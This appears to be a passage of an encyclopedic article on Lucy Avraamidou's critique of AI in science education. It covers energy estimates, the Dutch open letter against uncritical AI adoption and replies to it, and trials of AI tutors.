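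The phone comparison comes from *Power Hungry Processing*, in which Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023) measured the electricity AI models used on ten kinds of task. The least efficient image model used 11.49 kilowatt-hours (kWh) for 1,000 images. They first equated one image from this model with roughly one phone charge, based on a US Environmental Protection Agency figure of 0.012 kWh per charge. They later corrected this to about half a charge, using the agency's newer figure of 0.022 kWh. The median for image generation was much lower, at 1.35 kWh per 1,000 images, or about 6% of a phone charge per image.

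The comparison with Ireland comes from the data scientist Alex de Vries, who was describing what would happen if all of Google's nine billion daily searches became chatbot conversations. In an interview for Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity*, he said that this was "not going to happen like that", because Google would need $100 billion of hardware and suppliers could not deliver it quickly. He meant the example to show how much more energy-intensive online services could become, and critics who quote it as a forecast leave out his reservations.

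De Vries had also put a single ChatGPT request at about 3 watt-hours (Wh). Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates of AI energy use and adjusted them, as far as possible, to count the same parts of the system. Of the 33 estimates for a short chat answer, the one from de Vries was the highest. Five estimates for standard ChatGPT or Gemini answers, or for similar large services, lay between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. For comparison, Google put a web search at 0.3 Wh in 2009. Other uses of AI need far more:

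| Task | Typical energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| Short video | 124 | 4.3–944 |
| One task given to an AI agent | 150 | 60–290 |

Nine billion short answers a day, at 0.34 Wh each, would use about 1.1 terawatt-hours a year, compared with roughly 30 for Ireland. The early warnings therefore look much too high for ordinary chat in 2026, though they may have been less wrong at the time. Google reported that the energy used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, to 0.24 Wh. That implies about 8 Wh in May 2024, more than de Vries had estimated for ChatGPT.

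The figures in the last row are the least certain, because they come from a single analyst's logs and from assumptions about energy that no provider has measured in public. But they suggest why counting questions is a poor way to estimate a university's AI electricity use. In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Garland and Heneghan (2026) modelled the use of AI at Australian universities and found that the most demanding 10% of requests accounted for about 60% of the electricity. A university that multiplied a typical figure by the number of questions its staff and students typed would miss 70% of its AI electricity today, and up to 93% in a scenario for 2030, because it would overlook long, demanding tasks and the many further requests that an AI agent makes after a person has typed one.

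Their average estimate for a university of 20,000 students in 2026 was 17.3 megawatt-hours a year, which is less than 1 kWh per student, or about 40 phone charges. In the 2030 scenario, with AI built into much more of the university's work, it rises to about 14 kWh per student. The uncertainty is wide, and neither figure includes the energy used to train the models or make the hardware.

Avraamidou's premise still holds as a concern about growth and about companies that disclose too little. It is a weak reason for a student to avoid asking a chatbot about photosynthesis. Universities have a better reason to act on it, by asking suppliers for energy data before giving AI agents to everyone.

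### Researchers who see gains for science teaching

Other researchers in the field, such as Zhai and Crippen, argue that AI can help with old problems, including pupils' declining engagement, lessons that take little account of differences between pupils, and large gaps in achievement between rich and poor. It can score written explanations and drawn models almost as reliably as people can. This lets a teacher with a large class set more of this work, and pupils get feedback while they still remember what they were thinking. AI can also draft lesson plans and adjust materials for pupils who speak another language at home. In one of their examples, an online platform for science inquiry improved academic performance, especially among pupils who benefited from tailored support.

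Zhai and Crippen list dangers that include surveillance, opaque decisions and teachers left only to monitor software, and much of the list is close to Avraamidou's own criticism. They disagree with her about the remedy. They want principles for responsible use, with AI as a "partner" to teachers and pupils, whereas she doubts that schools can use these products responsibly while the industry sets the terms. Some of the gains they cite also come from tutoring and scoring systems like those in the 2023 review, so they too have to show that the results apply to generative AI.

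Erduran, a former president of ESERA, and Levrini argue that science lessons should cover AI because scientists use it. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins with great accuracy, and another system rediscovered Newton's law of gravitation from 30 years of observations of planets and moons. Pupils who never hear about this will have an outdated idea of how scientists work. Teachers could follow this advice without letting pupils use chatbots for homework, since a class can study how biologists use and check AlphaFold through a textbook and discussion. Most of Avraamidou's objections are to teaching with AI, and they apply less to teaching about it.

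Research on generative AI has since grown enough to have its own reviews. *Do Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) and Science Education Mix?*, a review by Cheung, Zerouali and colleagues, including Erduran, cites her commentary. Such reviews are a better place than the 22 older studies to look for evidence on whether her fears are justified.

### Gebru and Torres on artificial general intelligence

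In the commentary, Avraamidou also cites a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Gebru and Torres argue that so many companies want to build AGI because of seven ideologies, which they call TESCREAL after the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology, and longtermists hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

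Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the British and American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and argue that its racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while developers use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, summarises the argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary of the same title for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also covers their alternative of building systems with a well-defined purpose.

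This appealed to Avraamidou probably because much of her research is about people whom others judge against a narrow picture of the able scientist, and Gebru and Torres claim that a similarly narrow picture of the ideal human lies behind AGI. Their paper also offers a reason to distrust the industry's aims for education, if schools are only a market for products built for another purpose.

The historical argument has limits, though, because people today can hold an idea with ugly origins for other reasons. The seven movements also include people who disagree sharply about whether to speed AI up or slow it down. Torres replies that effective altruists and those who want to accelerate AI have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Even if that is true of some company founders, a physics teacher can't use it to judge whether a particular program helps pupils understand forces. The call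 for systems with a well-defined purpose is more useful to schools, and many of the older tools in the 2023 review would satisfy that requirement.

This citation is the closest Avraamidou comes to debates on AI safety. She appears to have made no public statement on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, or on the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Gebru and Torres criticize the people who worry most about extinction, but Avraamidou cites them on the industry's ideology, which does not mean she shares their view of that risk. Her own examples, such as the Kenyan labellers and the electricity bill, are of harms she believes AI is already causing.

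## Joint campaigns and the call for a critical stance, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 Avraamidou joined a campaign led by the cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij of Radboud University in Nijmegen. The group wanted Dutch universities to stop adopting AI without debate. It produced an open letter and a longer position paper, and Avraamidou put her name to both. Neither text shows who wrote which passage, so the claims can be attributed only to the group.

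### The open letter of June 2025

The letter, *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), went out on 27 June 2025 to the executive boards of Dutch universities and universities of applied sciences. It names 31 senders, about half of them from Radboud. Avraamidou is fourth on the list and the only one from Groningen. The senders ask universities to do five things:

- resist the introduction of AI into their software systems, "from Microsoft to OpenAI to Apple"
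- ban AI for student assignments, as they ban essay mills, which sell ready-written essays
- stop normalising the industry's hype about what AI can do
- strengthen the academic freedom of staff to apply these principles in their teaching, their research and the computer systems they have to use
- support critical thinking about AI, free from the conflicts of interest that come with industry funding

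They also want universities to reconsider any direct financial ties with AI companies.

The main argument for the ban is that AI deskills students. The senders believe that a university should teach students to deal with problems nobody has solved before, and that students need time to do their own assignments to learn this. They write that AI use "has been shown to hinder learning and deskill critical thought", but attach no source to the sentence. The long reading list after the letter includes Avraamidou's 2024 commentary and two works she had already drawn on, the TIME investigation into Kenyan data workers and the paper by Gebru and Torres.

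The senders don't explain how the ban would work. They write that policing cheating is not their role, yet someone would have to enforce the ban or move assignments into supervised rooms. The demand refers to AI use "in the classroom for student assignments", so it is unclear whether the ban would cover essays written at home.

By November 2026 the letter had 2,078 signatures, 1,919 of them verified. The signatories include students, a lawyer and a privacy officer as well as lecturers, so the total is a poor guide to what Dutch academics think. The organisers emailed the letter to Radboud's executive board on 8 July 2025 and asked supporters elsewhere in Dutch higher education to send it to their own employers. In July 2026 Guest reported that Radboud's board had still not replied. She did not report on other boards, which may have replied.

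### The position paper

The group set out its case more fully in *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, a paper by Guest, Suarez and 16 colleagues, including Avraamidou as fifteenth author. It appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in the journal *Digital Culture & Education* in 2026. Guest and colleagues compare AI companies with the tobacco and petroleum industries, whose reasoning people also once accepted uncritically. In the preprint, they had also complained that Microsoft Office now came bundled with chatbots and that neither staff nor students had a say in this.

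Guest explained the comparison with tobacco in Radboud University's *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*, a news item about the preprint. Tobacco companies paid for research at universities and then pointed to it as evidence that their products were healthy. Van Rooij added that the AI industry funds much of the academic research on AI and could distort it in the same way. This is a good reason to check who paid for a study. The comparison is less helpful for judging AI products, because smoking is harmful in any setting, while the effect of AI on learning seems to depend heavily on how teachers set it up.

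Guest and colleagues also reject several ideas that they attribute to the industry, including that universities must embrace AI because it is the future and that the present wave of hype is unlike earlier ones. They object to treating AI systems as if they were people, to assuming that all students now cheat with AI or all need it, and to the phrase "generative AI", which they think companies use to dazzle people and avoid scrutiny.

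They are right that universities have a choice, at least about their own contracts and examinations. Universities have much less control over what students use at home.

Guest and colleagues ask universities to counter the industry's marketing and to protect critical thinking, expertise, academic freedom and scientific integrity. For research, they rely on five principles: honesty, scrupulousness, transparency, independence and responsibility. Honesty rules out using AI secretly, for example, and scrupulousness limits researchers to products validated for the particular scientific task. Most commercial chatbots would fail to meet at least one principle because their makers disclose too little about how they work. But the principles would permit a well-documented open system that does one job reliably.

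### Replies to the letter and the paper

Egon Willighagen of Maastricht University was sympathetic to the letter but took weeks to decide whether to sign it. In *AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), he wrote that he got stuck on the first paragraphs several times, partly because the letter doesn't define AI. The senders also appeal to "the spirit" of the EU's AI Act, so he went through the 144-page law. He found that it exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and concluded that it does not apply to academia. His conclusion is too broad, because a commercial chatbot is not built solely for research, even when a scientist uses it.

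Willighagen could not accept a literal classroom ban because he thought it mattered when and how students use AI. He agreed that lecturers who test students through essays must keep AI out of the writing, or they end up testing the software. But he suspected that a ban could distract universities from the more basic question of whether essays are a good test of scientific knowledge. He ended by urging his readers to sign.

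Rune Norderhaug, a researcher in Sausalito, California, signed a counter-letter dated 12 July 2025, *Allow the adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), and was still its only signatory that November. Much of the text, including two of its six demands, repeats the original word for word, but it leaves out the ban and the call to keep AI out of university software. One new argument is that people routinely hand part of a mental task to an outside aid, such as notes, so they can concentrate on the rest. This is a fair objection to treating every use of AI as deskilling, though it depends on which part of the task a student hands over, since someone who takes notes in a lecture still has to understand it.

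Norderhaug's other main point is that some disabled students depend on tools such as text-to-speech programs that contain neural networks, the technology behind most current AI. The original letter makes no exception for these students. A university that adopted the ban as written would need to add one, and the letter's senders would probably not object, since many of them work on inclusion.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack objected to the position paper in *Against the “Against”*, a post on his blog, Replication Index, which he acknowledges writing with ChatGPT's help. He complains that Guest and colleagues treat all use of AI as uncritical, and he gives four examples of use he considers critical. Students and reviewers can question a chatbot about statistical methods, practise weighing one theory against another, or get help with a difficult text before they read the original. Schimmack,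 a non-native speaker, also uses AI to polish his English so that reviewers judge his ideas instead of his fluency.

The paper's principles are a partial answer to Schimmack, since rules about disclosure and validation make sense only if some AI use is acceptable. His example about language is harder to answer, particularly for Avraamidou. A reviewer who marks down a good argument for its clumsy English denies recognition to a competent person, as happened to the physicists she interviewed. Schimmack offers no data on whether AI editing changes reviewers' decisions, but given her approach to identity, Avraamidou should take this possible benefit seriously.

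### A trial that found harm and a trial that found gains

The best evidence for the senders' claim about learning is a trial missing from their reading list, although a preprint had been public for almost a year. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school pupils AI tutors based on GPT-4. As Dolan (2026) describes it in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in about fifty classes at one large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session a teacher explained the topic, the pupils practised with help, and then they sat an exam without help.

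One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, which behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor. The researchers had given it the correct solutions and teacher-designed instructions to offer hints instead of answers.

During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the textbook group, but the GPT Base group did 17% worse. Judging by the chat logs, this was probably because most pupils with GPT Base asked for the answer, which was correct only 51% of the time, and copied it. They later felt they had learned as much as everyone else.

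This is deskilling in the sense of failing to acquire a skill. It also complicates the senders' defence of students against charges of laziness. The practice problems counted towards the pupils' grades, so asking for the answer may have been a sensible response to the rules, but it still lowered their exam marks. The trial covered one subject at one school over a short period, when chatbots were new. More recently, FutureEd's *From the Field* discusses a working paper of June 2026, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of growing evidence that students use AI to skip the mental effort that leads to learning.

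A trial at Harvard found the opposite effect with a different kind of tool. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, studied 194 students on a large physics course. In one week, half worked at home with an AI tutor while the others attended an active learning class, where students work on problems instead of only listening. The groups swapped the following week. The lessons covered surface tension and fluid flow, with a short test before and after each. The researchers had written worked solutions into the tutor and made it take students through every problem in order.

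The median score was 2.75 before the lessons, 4.5 after the AI lesson and 3.5 after the class. Students typically spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with about 60 minutes of learning in class. Kestin and colleagues concluded that students learned more than twice as much with AI, because the median rose by 1.75 points after the AI lesson and 0.75 after the class.

That calculation exaggerates the difference. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning: a re-analysis* (2026) compares each student's result with their earlier score, and by that measure the median gain with AI is about 30% larger rather than more than twice as large. Only 63% of the students completed both lessons. Those students scored about 16% higher on the test after the AI lesson. In the abstract of the published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), the researchers claim only that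 students learned "significantly more".

A real advantage remains, but some of it may come from studying at home at one's own pace rather than from AI. Two lessons also can't show what students remember months later.

The two trials are compatible. Bastani and colleagues found harm from a chatbot that gave answers on request but none from one that gave hints. Kestin and colleagues advise against AI wherever students are likely to use it to avoid thinking. Together the trials support keeping ordinary chatbots out of practice work, but they don't support excluding a carefully built tutor, as a strict reading of the letter might.

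### What AI can do

The open letter's third demand includes the claim that AI technologies "do not have the advertised capacities". The letter doesn't specify which capacities, and companies advertise so many that the claim is bound to be true of some. The researchers were more definite that September, when Radboud University quoted them as saying that AI cannot produce academic work of real quality.

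That is now wrong, at least in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach and found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An outside mathematician's computer checks also confirmed it, according to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In autumn 2023, GPT Base got about half of its answers to school mathematics problems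 wrong.

Computer-checked proofs also limit the senders' argument that AI models have no concern for truth and so produce text that is at best accidentally true. When a computer can check every step, the model's lack of concern for truth does not matter. But most academic writing has no such check, so someone who reads an AI-written literature review still has to look up the references.

None of this weakens the case for keeping AI out of some assignments. A student can copy a correct answer as easily as a wrong one, and has less reason to question it. Students don't necessarily learn more from a better model either. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between versions of the models, even though ChatGPT-4 is better at reasoning than ChatGPT-3.5. The senders could have defended their ban using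 only the evidence about learning. By also insisting that AI does not work as advertised, they made part of their case depend on a claim that was likely to become outdated.

### "Demystifying AI" and AI literacy

Avraamidou then wrote again with Dagmar Heeg, her co-author on the 2023 review. Their article *Demystifying AI* appeared online in the journal Prospects on 8 April 2026, according to the University of Groningen. They argue that people in education have generally welcomed AI for undocumented benefits, such as less work for teachers, fairer outcomes and teaching adapted to each pupil, while researchers have largely failed to address its limitations. Heeg and Avraamidou list biased algorithms, the dominance of one culture's outlook, discrimination, the use of private data and unequal access, and worry that these will widen gaps in learning, especially for minority students.

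"Undocumented" was too strong a word by 2026. The Harvard trial had measured gains from a tutor that let students set their own pace, and Heeg and Avraamidou's own review had reported that older systems affected achievement. The word fits the promise of fairer outcomes better, since neither of the two trials was designed to test whether AI narrows the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged pupils.

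They also argue that the mystique around AI has led researchers to neglect what is already known about learning as a social activity. The Harvard result is awkward for this argument, because students learned more alone with an AI tutor than among their classmates, and reported feeling more engaged and motivated. But when Kestin and colleagues asked students whether they felt confident they could learn difficult physics with enough effort, the answers did not differ significantly between the two kinds of lesson. That question is the closest in the trial to Avraamidou's research on identity, but the researchers did not ask whether students felt that anyone saw them as physicists.

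As a remedy, Heeg and Avraamidou propose "critical AI literacies". AI literacy usually means the knowledge and skills a person needs to understand, judge and use AI systems. An AI literacy framework sets these out so that schools can plan lessons and train teachers. Heeg and Avraamidou compare current frameworks and discuss their potential and limitations. They also make recommendations, based on a critical stance, for future research, teacher education and curriculum design. A lesson on using AI well might teach pupils to write a clear request and check the answer, while a lesson on critical literacy would also have them ask whose data the system was built from, who profits from it, and whether they should use it for the task at all.

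Avraamidou has also worked on teaching about AI outside the classroom. Her publications listed by the University of Groningen include *Fostering Dialogue on AI Ethics and Biases Through an Issue-Based Traveling Exhibition*, which takes the subject into the kind of informal setting she has studied since her time in London.

*Demystifying AI* is more permissive than the open letter about whether to use AI at all. In the abstract, Heeg and Avraamidou say they want to foster fair, ethical and responsible use "where appropriate", but they also write of responsible use "if any", which leaves open the possibility of not using AI. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that Avraamidou changed her mind. The letter is a compromise among 31 senders and its demands are directed at universities, while the article is about education more generally. Someone could also support banning AI from assignments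 while allowing it elsewhere.

The two positions conflict over some lessons. A lecturer might ask students to put the same question to a chatbot in several languages, compare the answers and write about the biases they find. That would be a good exercise in critical AI literacy, but the ban as worded would forbid it.
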